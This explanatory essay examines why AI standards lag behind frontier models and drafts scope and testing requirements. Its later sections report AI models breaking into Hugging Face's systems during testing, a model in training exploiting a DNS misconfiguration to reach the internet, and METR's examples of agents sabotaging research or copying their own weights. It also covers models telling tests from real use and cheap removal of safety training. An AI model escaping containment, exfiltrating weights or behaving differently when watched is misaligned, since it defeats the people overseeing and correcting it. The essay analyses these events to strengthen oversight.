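# Why AI standards lag behind the most capable AI systems, and how to write the missing requirements

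## What AI standards are and who writes them

AI standards are documents that set out agreed rules or guidance for building, testing and managing artificial intelligence. Committees of experts write them, mostly within long-established international and European bodies, and companies usually decide for themselves whether to follow them. Early standards covered vocabulary, the management of AI inside an organisation, and risk in general. Few standards contain anything specific to the most capable models, although legislators and developers increasingly refer to standards in their rules for governing those models.

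A general-purpose AI model can perform many tasks, and companies can build it into many products. Familiar examples are the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is at or near the highest capability of its time and is able, or likely to be able, to contribute to severe harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. Most general-purpose models are not frontier models. Laws tend to set the boundary with a numerical threshold, usually an amount of computing power.

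The lack of suitable standards now matters in practice in California, where the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The act requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework covering ten subjects. The first, as listed in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, is how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", but the provision names no standard. Other subjects include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the resulting safeguards, the use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model used internally circumvents the company's oversight.

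Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first major developer to publish its plan for complying with California's AI safety law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control of the AI system. Anthropic also holds a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. When it announced the certificate, Anthropic listed established roles and responsibilities, oversight, and appropriate information for users. The certificate is worth something to a customer because an outside auditor examined the company's management and found that it met the standard. But ISO/IEC 42001 sets no level of skill in biology or hacking at which a developer must hold a model back, and it contains no test for whether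 a model has reached one, so Anthropic had to decide both itself.

Other developers are in the same position. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared international risk-management standards with the frontier safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when they appear. The concrete tools came from the companies: lists of frontier risks, triggers for testing, and capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that set off extra safeguards or a decision not to proceed. The standards were often abstract, and their drafters did not have frontier AI in mind. But the frameworks often left unstated what the company meant by risk, why it had chosen a given threshold, and how a test result translated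 into the likelihood and severity of harm. The standards drew on decades of practice in these matters.

### What makes a document a standard

Anthropic used the word "standards" loosely when it described what it wanted from a federal transparency scheme, writing in a statement on its SB 53 framework that standards should be "flexible, lightweight requirements". Standards bodies use the word more strictly. In *Directives, Part 2*, the manual for everyone who drafts their texts, ISO/IEC (2021) define a standard as a document that people have agreed by consensus and a recognised body has approved, and that provides rules or guidance for common and repeated use. An influential paper from one laboratory doesn't meet this definition, even if many people follow it.

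A standard is also not binding by itself. Under the same manual, only something outside the standard, such as a law or contract that refers to it, can oblige anyone to follow it.

The verb in a standard's sentence determines how binding it is. "Shall" marks a requirement, which anyone claiming to conform has to meet without deviation. "Should" marks a recommendation, a course of action that the drafters think particularly suitable, but an organisation can decline it and still claim to conform. "May" gives permission, and "can" describes a possibility. Drafters use "must" only for constraints that exist independently of the standard, not for the standard's own requirements, which may surprise readers used to legislation. The manual's example is that buildings in Japan must be earthquake-resistant because the country is seismically active.

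For anyone searching for rules on frontier models, the documents' titles are a poor guide to what they require. ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk, offers guidance and sets no requirements for developers to meet. ISO and IEC also publish Technical Reports, which are not allowed to contain requirements or even recommendations. A long catalogue of AI publications can therefore contain few requirements.

### The bodies

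The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are private organisations. ISO's members are national standards bodies, and IEC's are national committees for electrical and electronic technology. They run a joint committee on AI, known as SC 42, in which national delegations have equal votes. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes SC 42 as the most active and best-established body in the field, with publications on terminology, the robustness of neural networks and risk management. One drawback, according to the same study, is that the public must pay to read most of the standards, because ISO and IEC are partly funded by selling them.

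In Europe the corresponding bodies are CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and CENELEC, its electrotechnical counterpart. They set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. Part of its work is to draft harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests in order to turn a law's requirements, here those of the EU's AI Act, into technical specifications. The Commission's published FAQ lists ten areas in its request, including risk management, record keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity. The standards cover "high-risk" AI systems, a term that in the Act refers mainly to sensitive uses, such as sorting job applicants. A modest program can therefore be high-risk, while a frontier model as such is not. The Commission also found that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management the Act requires, so it asked for a new standard on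 that subject. A certificate like Anthropic's would therefore not be enough to show that even an ordinary high-risk product complies with the Act.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, describes its role as producing voluntary guidelines and supporting voluntary, market-driven international standards. It mostly does not issue AI standards in the strict sense itself. It contributes to standards partly through a consortium of outside organisations, whose members write "zero drafts", early texts that they pass to the private-sector standards process (ExecutiveGov, *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*). A 2026 NIST publication lists topics that urgently need standards: terminology, testing methods, risk-based management, security and privacy, transparency between companies in a supply chain, and training data. None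 of these topics is specific to frontier models, though testing methods could include tests for dangerous capabilities.

NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) handles frontier models. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and works with NIST staff to help industry develop voluntary standards. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026. The change follows a late September 2026 executive order directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence". For now, both terms cover the same technologies, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

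CAISSI and two US security agencies have issued ten voluntary practices that directly address frontier developers. They cover incidents in which an AI agent, during training or testing, acts without instruction in ways that undermine its operator's controls. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists examples such as confirming containment before an agent resumes work. The practices are closer to what a frontier developer needs than most published standards, but they are government advice, and no developer has to claim conformity with them.

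The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, publishes reports on subjects such as the common elements of frontier safety frameworks. It lets the people who know most about the models agree on a text without waiting for dozens of national delegations, but they are also the people the text would constrain. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society with a large American membership, and the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, also write AI standards, but neither has the standing of SC 42 in this field.

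### Four kinds of standard

The plug on an office network cable has a product standard, IEC 60603-7-1, which specifies the connector's characteristics. The IEC 60512 series of test-method standards describes how to measure such connectors. Using both, a buyer and a manufacturer can settle by measurement whether a plug is good enough, without either needing to know how the other runs its business.

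ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard. It covers how an organisation assigns responsibilities, reviews its own work and improves. Managing risk is one part of this, and some standards cover only that part. One of them is ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts the general risk-management standard, ISO 31000, to AI. Under such standards, an organisation identifies risks, analyses them, evaluates them against its risk criteria and then treats them. Risk criteria define how the organisation judges a risk's significance and whether the risk is acceptable. Since each organisation chooses its own criteria, two developers could follow the same steps with equal care and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

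Under the ISO/IEC drafting manual, drafters should express requirements in terms of performance wherever possible. A standard for a table, for example, should state how much load the table must bear and how stable it must be, rather than prescribe four wooden legs. Drafters should also usually specify tests on the finished product rather than the manufacturing process, with exceptions for products like pressure vessels, where someone may have to inspect how the maker built them.

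AI standards have mostly developed the other way round. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* recounts that the standards bodies began with terminology and then moved to process and management, leaving more to do on measurement and product testing. This is probably because nobody can write a performance requirement without an agreed way to measure performance. AI is still some way from having one. NIST announced a draft guide to scoring language models on fixed sets of tasks in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and wrote there that consistent evaluation practices "are only beginning to emerge". In November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a draft on a more dangerous subject for comment until 22 February 2027. Uplift is the extra ability that people gain from using a model.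 Both drafts would help a developer to design tests, but neither is a standard.

### Laws, codes of practice and company policies

Laws such as SB 53 and the EU's AI Act bind companies whether or not they agree with them. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary tool, endorsed by the European Commission, that helps developers comply with the Act's duties for general-purpose models. According to the Commission, only harmonised standards can bring a presumption of conformity, which means that if a company follows the standard, the authorities have to show that it has nonetheless broken the law. Company policies, including frontier safety frameworks, need only the company's own approval.

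In practice the categories overlap. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it wrote and published. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study of American state bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding bills had made little progress, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law.

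So the law refers developers to standards, but the standards contain little on dangerous capabilities, and developers rely on their own practices, which then shape the law. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm note, describes how California also uses standards to help define its terms. Each year, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of "frontier model", and it considers thresholds in international standards when it does so. Relying on developers' own practices can be defended on the ground that company policies can change as fast as the models do. However, each developer then chooses its own criteria, which makes it hard for outsiders to compare developers.

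It also limits what auditors can do. Assurance means producing and checking evidence that a system or organisation meets stated requirements. Schellman Compliance provided this assurance when it certified Anthropic against ISO/IEC 42001, and the ANSI National Accreditation Board had accredited Schellman as a certifier. These checks cover only what the standard requires, so if no standard contains a rule on biological capabilities, no certificate of conformity with a standard can cover them.

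### When a requirement fits

A directly fitting requirement applies to a frontier model as written, states what the developer must do, and allows someone else to check whether the developer did it. ISO and IEC drafters must already meet the last condition. They may include only requirements that people can verify objectively, so their drafting manual bans phrases such as "sufficiently strong".

Consider a sentence of a familiar type, invented here as an illustration:

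> The organisation shall take appropriate measures to manage the risks of its advanced AI systems.

The "shall" makes it look like a requirement. But "advanced" leaves every developer free to decide whether a given model counts, and "appropriate measures" could mean six months of testing or one meeting. An auditor would have nothing to compare the developer's conduct with. It fails on all three counts. Now compare:

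> Before first making a frontier model available outside the company, the developer shall test the model against each capability threshold in its frontier safety framework. For each threshold, the developer shall record the date, method and result of the test, and whether the model reached the threshold.

If "frontier model" is defined, a developer knows whether this requirement applies, what to do and by when. An auditor can list the thresholds in the framework, look for a dated record for each one, and compare those dates with the release date. A missing or late record is a failure, and two auditors should reach the same conclusion.

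Plenty of useful clauses do not fit in this sense. A rule that top management shall assign responsibility for AI risk is clear and easy to check, but it applies to the company and would be the same for a company that made spam filters. A clause that fits can still be weak. A developer could fully satisfy the second sentence above by setting very high thresholds and running feeble tests. The obvious remedy is a performance requirement that limits how much help a model may give a novice with a dangerous task. But ISO and IEC drafters could not put that into a standard today without a test method to verify it.

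## Deciding which models the requirements cover

A requirement to test every frontier model before release works only if people agree on which models are frontier models. A standard specifies this in its scope clause. The clause can't simply repeat the general definition, which depends on capability, because a developer planning a training run doesn't know how capable its model will be or how capable rival models will be by then. Legislators have used proxies instead: the computing power used for training, test results, the developer's revenue, or a decision by an authority.

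### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The July 2026 amendments did not change that figure, as the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51* shows.

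California's threshold is ten times higher. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the state's page for its first yearly review of the definitions, gives the same figure. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* reports that an expert panel proposed much stronger rules in November 2026, but that these were still only recommendations on 4 December.

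What a model can do matters more than how many operations were used to train it, and Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, concedes that regulating capabilities would be more direct. But governments often learn of a capability only after training, or even after release, whereas a developer has to plan its computing budget in advance. The EU uses this advance planning in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), under which a developer should estimate the total number of operations before its main training run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission.

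For many language models the estimate takes one multiplication:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of text the model learns from. The 6 is there because processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Take a model with 200 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

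6 × (200 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations

This model is above the EU's threshold and below California's. The Commission accepts estimates within a margin of 30%, which here gives a range of about 1.7 to 3.1 × 10^25, still between the two thresholds.

The Commission gives the formula for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for those it is better to enter only the active parameters. If the model above had 2 trillion parameters in total, entering that total would give 2.4 × 10^26 and wrongly put the model over California's threshold.

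An outsider who doesn't know the parameters can instead estimate the computation from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. On 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at half their peak speed, the example would take about 56 days. An auditor with access to the data centre's records could check these figures, but members of the public mostly couldn't.

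Compute is a crude measure of danger, because a developer can waste it or learn to do more with less. Heavy use of compute is a good reason to examine a model, but a model's falling below a threshold is poor evidence that it needs no examination. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning as developments that undermine the EU's compute threshold. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, conclude that compute should set "a floor, not a ceiling".

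### Measured capability

EU law uses compute as a proxy for capability. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to rise over time. A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold can try to show that the model falls below that level, for example with benchmark results. The developer bears the burden of proof, and safeguards are not grounds for exemption. California's definition has no such exemption, so a model that used 10^26 operations is a frontier model even if it performs poorly.

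Ordinary benchmarks are a weak basis for a scope clause because, as Toh and Jain note, test questions leak into the training data (contamination) and models score so high that the test no longer separates them (saturation). Toh and Jain would give most weight to dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure, for example, how much a model helps with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. These evaluations come closest to what a frontier standard is about, but they cost the most, and only someone with access to the model can repeat them.

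If the requirements cover only models that do well on a test, developers have an incentive to test less, because that improves their chances of staying out of scope. A test of a finished model also comes too late to determine whether the requirements applied during training.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argued that size alone was not enough to categorize models and that the categories should also reflect evaluations of risk and a model's "downstream footprint", according to Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*. The legislature nevertheless chose compute and revenue, which are easier to apply.

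### Company size and designation

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the developer's revenue. Any company that trains one is a "frontier developer" with some duties, but only a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, has to publish a safety framework.

Revenue is easy to check from audited accounts and is a fair guide to which companies can afford compliance staff, but it is a poor measure of danger. A start-up with several billion dollars from investors and no product to sell would count as small. The legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but it also recorded in the act that their models might pose catastrophic risks in future. In January, the California Legislative Analyst's Office's *Fiscal Impact Estimate Report* (2026) reviewed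 a ballot proposal that defines frontier AI companies somewhat differently, partly by whether they do substantial AI research and development in the state.

An authority can also name models one by one. The European Commission may designate a model that it judges equivalent to those with high-impact capabilities, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria in the European Union's *Annex XIII* (2024) include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and the training compute, which can be indicated by cost, time or energy use. Designation can cover a model that no fixed threshold covers, but the authority has to find the model first and needs staff who can assess it. Developers also get less warning than they would under a fixed threshold. They can ask for a reassessment, but not until six months after the designation.

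Standards bodies can't use this method themselves because they have no power to inspect models. A standard can only adopt the designations that public authorities make.

Australia has yet to choose among these methods. On 10 November 2026 its government announced mandatory protections for "frontier AI" companies, describing frontier AI as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge, but it set no thresholds. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), it is still undecided whether the test will be based on compute, capability, revenue or something else.

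### Hard cases

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The Commission's guidelines count the operations spent generating the small model's training data, unless that data is publicly accessible, but not the compute used to train the larger model. Suppose a developer trains a 20-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, all written by the 200-billion-parameter model above. Training the small model takes 1.2 × 10^24 operations and generating the text takes about 4 × 10^24. The total is roughly half the EU's threshold and about a twentieth of California's, however capable the small model is. A revenue threshold would also miss the model if its developer is small, so only a capability test or a designation could cover it.

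Many models do better on hard problems when they have more time, and therefore more computation, to work on them. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the EU counts computation used before deployment, while California counts training and later modifications. So a customer who pays for a hundred times more computation per question may get a considerably more capable system, but neither the EU nor California would count the extra computation. Capability tests can detect the improvement, but only if the testers let the model work for as long as a determined user would.

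Anyone can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it. Under the Commission's guidelines, they normally become the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that threshold is 8 × 10^24 operations. Removing a model's safety training costs far less. Toh and Jain review experiments that did it for a few hundred dollars or less. California defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, the qualifying amount of compute, which appears to leave out a person who only fine-tunes.

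A scope clause can't do much about someone who anonymously removes a model's safeguards, because that person won't claim conformity with a voluntary standard. It makes more sense to require the original developer to test the model with its safeguards removed before publishing the weights.

California's law covers developers from the moment they start training a model, even if they never release it. It is less clear whether the EU's rules cover a model that a company uses only to help design its next one. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But its guidelines treat some internal use as placing a model on the market, for instance when the use is essential to a product or service for others.

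**A threshold overtaken by general progress.** Belfield wrote that compute thresholds were meant to rise over time so that they would affect only a small number of systems, but the EU's threshold hasn't risen. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that, as of April 2026, tens of models looked set to pass it within months and the Commission had not committed to an update. France and Germany had wanted a higher threshold since at least the previous summer, to ease the burden on local companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*).

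Raising the compute threshold would address only one effect of progress. More models exceed the threshold over time, but developers also need less compute to reach a given dangerous ability, so a higher threshold would exempt more models that have it. California's yearly review, with its first report due by 1 January 2027, will face the same conflict. The department must also prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify, and a capability test does badly on all three.

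### A draft scope clause

The following draft uses compute to decide which models require testing, and mostly uses those test results to decide which models the rest of the standard covers.

> **Scope**
>
> This document applies in full to a general-purpose AI model, including one that only its developer uses, if:
>
> a) the developer has used, or plans to use, more than 10^26 operations to train it;
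>
> b) a test under Clause 5 has shown that it reaches a capability threshold in Annex A; or
>
> c) a public authority has designated it under a law on severe risks from AI models.
>
> Only Clause 5 (Testing) applies to any other general-purpose AI model if:
>
> d) the developer has used, or plans to use, more than 10^25 operations to train it; or
>
> e) the developer distilled it from a model to which this document applies in full.
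>
> This document stops applying in full to a model that meets only condition a) once an independent assessor confirms that, without its safeguards, the model reaches no capability threshold in Annex A.
>
> An organisation that modifies another developer's model is the developer of a new model if the modification uses more than a third as many operations as the original training, or if a test under Clause 5 shows that the modified model reaches a capability threshold that the original did not.

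Under the ISO/IEC drafting manual, a scope states facts and the requirements come later, so the clause uses "applies" and never "shall". Clause 5 would have to set the test conditions. Most importantly, testers would have to switch off the safeguards and allow as much computation as any user, including the developer's own staff, can get. Annex A would list the capability thresholds, which have to be written separately. The definitions would also have to specify which operations count. Following the Commission's guidelines would be simplest, because developers then wouldn't have to keep two sets of figures.

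The draft uses two compute thresholds so that the developer of the 2.4 × 10^25 model has to test it, and whether the remaining requirements apply depends on the result. A single threshold at 10^25 would subject the model, along with tens of others, to every requirement before anyone knew whether it was dangerous, while a single threshold at 10^26 would not require anyone to test it.

The capability thresholds in condition b) don't rise with the state of the art, because a model that can help a novice make a weapon is no less dangerous when a newer model can help more. This departs from the EU's approach and stretches the meaning of "frontier", since an older model can stay in scope after better ones have overtaken it. The compute figures, by contrast, are only a guess at which models should be tested, and the committee should review them every year.

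The criteria leave out revenue because a company's revenue doesn't affect what its model can do. There is a reasonable case for asking small companies for less paperwork, and individual requirements can do that without changing which models are covered.

Condition e) will be unpopular because developers distil a great many small models, most of them harmless, and each would need a test. This much testing is tolerable only if Clause 5 starts with a cheap screening stage that quickly exempts weak models.

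The draft also doesn't require a company to test a model trained from scratch with fewer than 10^25 operations, even if the company used better methods than its rivals. Such a model comes into scope only if somebody tests it anyway or an authority designates it. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would cover more of these models, but many more developers would then have to test models that are probably harmless.

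## Listing what the most capable models need beyond ordinary assurance

Companies already run many checks on general-purpose AI. These ordinary assurance checks produce evidence that a system gives reliable answers, doesn't discriminate, protects personal data, is adequately documented and suits its intended use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that most AI risk-management standards were written for narrow systems, which are built for one kind of task.

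Suppose a phone company uses OpenAI's model Astra to answer questions about bills. The company's staff would check whether the answers are right, whether customers with poor English get worse answers, and whether one customer can see another's bill. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, concluded that the model met the developer's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The phone company could test its assistant for a year without learning this, because answering questions about bills doesn't require that ability.

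| | Astra as a customer-service assistant | Astra as a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| What assessors examine | The finished assistant, with its instructions, data and tools | The model with and without safeguards, plus the developer's training systems and security |
| When | Before launch and while in service | From before training until after release |
| Against which harms | Wrong advice, discrimination, leaked customer data | Weapons of mass destruction, major cyberattacks, loss of control |
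| With what evidence | Error rates in real or realistic conversations | Capability tests, expert judgement, attempts to defeat safeguards, near-misses |
| Who can check | The phone company or most competent consultants | The developer and a few outsiders with access and specialist skills |
| What they decide | Whether to launch, fix, restrict or withdraw the assistant | Whether to start or continue training, allow internal use, and release the model |

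The columns overlap a little. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers only risks that arise at the frontier of capability, and drops bias, privacy and copyright, which the first edition covered. It rightly keeps a chapter on reliability, since an agent that makes mistakes can do damage in either role.

### Harm before there is a product

Ordinary assurance examines training mostly to find causes of later faults in the product, such as unrepresentative data. But training or testing a frontier model can itself cause harm. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), OpenAI's models autonomously broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing in July 2026.

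This can happen because of how developers now train agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, often by running code and using tools, and the training process rewards success. The developer has to give the model some freedom to act before anyone knows what the model has learned to do with that freedom. If the easiest way to complete a task involves leaving the test environment, a sufficiently capable agent may find it.

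METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that tests before release do not catch a model misbehaving during training or internal use. Its examples were an agent that sabotages research or copies its own weights out of the company. METR pointed out that research on dangerous pathogens needs strong security long before anyone uses the results. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) adds misuse by insiders and theft to the dangers before release. The Hugging Face breach was a real case of the general problem, though Axios described a break-in rather than the sabotage or copied weights in METR's examples.

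Proposals for governing these models have therefore moved to earlier stages of their development. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early case for separate safety standards, focused mainly on deployment, proposing risk assessments before it and monitoring after it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches the "High" threshold, and during development for a model that reaches "Critical", whether or not it plans to release the model. By October 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute, which wants to help developers agree on best practice, was treating the early stages as a general concern. It wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress had outpaced several risk-management practices, "especially with risks now emerging earlier, during AI development itself".

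OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes the three stages in which the company now reviews its models: research, internal use and release. A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next, and each review considers whether the protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and for what it can access.

In research, OpenAI can't yet rely on the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers intend. The company therefore relies mainly on monitoring and sandboxes (isolated computing environments), and trains frontier models without live internet access. Teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes so that staff can find the gaps.

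According to a summary of the post by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, employees who start using a model for practical work can give it access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. At that point OpenAI relies more on alignment, real-time monitoring and system-level controls to stop the model from leaking data or getting round restrictions. Once the model is released, people outside the company can use it too.

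Passing one review is therefore poor evidence that a model would pass another. The phone company's copy of Astra might be able to read bills and issue small refunds, while an OpenAI engineer's copy might be able to change the code that trains the next model. The internal use could well be more dangerous, although ordinary product assurance would barely cover it.

OpenAI is describing its own controls, and it decides what is sufficient. It says only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions. The controls have also failed since July. IT之家 reports that on 20 September a model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It had already been tightening network restrictions in August, according to Help Net Security's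 *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

The developer might have met a requirement to "train the model in a sandbox" even on the day of the escape. Requiring the developer to attack its own containment before a run, and to show that it can stop the run, would be more useful. OpenAI says its "Control Room" can halt further model output within 35 seconds of a stop order, and an outsider could check a figure like that by timing a test.

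The most capable models also need tamper-proof records, since an agent that has escaped its limits might alter the evidence. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that OpenAI's September guidelines for reinforcement learning recommend tamper-proof storage of agents' activity and automatic pauses when a monitor raises a serious alarm. The guidelines don't cover internal use or release.

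The voluntary practices that CAISSI and two US security agencies issued in October cover the decision to start a training run, evaluation or deployment. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes a structured risk assessment beforehand, with work starting only when the organisation's leadership is satisfied with the risk. One assessment can cover several runs, which reduces paperwork. But leaders who are too easily satisfied would also meet this condition.

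### Harms without an accident record

The phone company can measure how often its assistant is wrong by checking a random sample of conversations, but nobody can estimate the risk of a catastrophe this way. If staff check 2,000 conversations and find 40 bad answers, the error rate is about 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.4% to 2.6%.

Suppose a developer has released 20 models and none has caused a catastrophe. If each release carried the same independent risk p, the probability of such a clean record is:

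(1 − p)^20

This equals 5% when p is about 0.14, so by the same 95% standard, the clean record can't rule out a risk as high as 14% per release. The assumption of equal risk is also generous, because later models are more capable than earlier ones.

Assessors therefore use dangerous-capability evaluations to look for the abilities a disaster would require. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how the industry carries them out. A positive result shows what a person could do with the model, but not how many people would try or whether the safeguards would stop them.

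Developers fill that gap with other evidence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists outside research, expert advice, experience with other models, monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents. Under OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company writes one report on whether a model has crossed a threshold and another on whether its safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group uses both to assess the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after safeguards. This assessment is still a judgement, whereas the phone company can compare its 2% with the error rate of human staff.

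Developers may also have to make decisions without clear test results. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons, according to Bengio and colleagues, who also found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Good behaviour in a test may therefore not carry over.

Near-misses are the closest thing to an accident record, so they are more useful here than in most industries. A developer that reports only disasters may have nothing to report until it is too late. The US agencies define a near-miss as an event that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. They ask organisations to share such events with the government voluntarily, according to National Law Review.

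### Protecting the weights

If the phone company's assistant starts giving bad advice, the company can switch it off. OpenAI can block an account, filter requests or withdraw the model. These remedies work only if the company controls the computers that run the model. Someone who steals the weights, the numbers that training produces, can run a copy elsewhere without the developer's filters or monitoring. The thief can also remove the model's safety training at little cost. Even if the police find one copy, they can't know whether there are others.

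The usual certificate in this area is for ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it is a management-system standard, so an outside auditor checks how the organisation chooses and maintains its controls, such as those for access rights, suppliers and incident handling. The phone company would reasonably want such a certificate from a supplier that holds its customers' data.

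But the standard doesn't specify which attackers the controls have to defeat. A payroll firm and a frontier developer can both hold a certificate, although a foreign intelligence service might put far more effort into attacking the developer. RAND, an American research organisation, acknowledged in a 2024 report that existing security frameworks were a strong foundation, but said that developers and policymakers lacked a shared way to describe threats and the security a developer had achieved.

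RAND proposed a scale of five security levels. Its report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack model weights and estimates how feasible each is for different attackers, from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 is meant to stop a state that has made the developer a priority target. The speaker guessed that most frontier developers were between levels 2 and 3, but stressed that none of this was public. The talk is undated, so developers may have improved since.

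Later work has turned the top level into detailed requirements. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from May 2026, calls for data-centre security standards that suit frontier development, slow the work no more than necessary, and can change as threats do. Despite its title, it is a research paper, not a standard in the ISO/IEC sense. It aims for security that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the most capable states. The qualifier "plausibly" is warranted because an auditor can check that a listed control is in place, but can't stage a full attack by a major intelligence service to see whether the controls are enough.

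Graded levels still improve on a general certificate, because the developer must name the attacker it has prepared for. The developer of a frontier model must count the model itself among the attackers. The US agencies use the term "control incident" when the AI system is the source of the incident, rather than the target as a computer system is in an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The agencies are particularly concerned about the copying of model weights and the running of unmonitored copies, National Law Review reports.

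Security levels are of no use for a model whose developer publishes the weights, because publication is then the irreversible step.

### Who can check, and what they decide

A consultant could test the phone company's assistant through an ordinary customer account. To check OpenAI's finding about Astra, an outsider would need the model without its safeguards, a lot of computing power, and experts who can recognise a working exploit. Axios reported in July that the pace of development and the cost of computing were putting pressure on the people who do this work. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed in November to give four evaluators access to internal models and records. One of them, METR, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, well before customers see the result.

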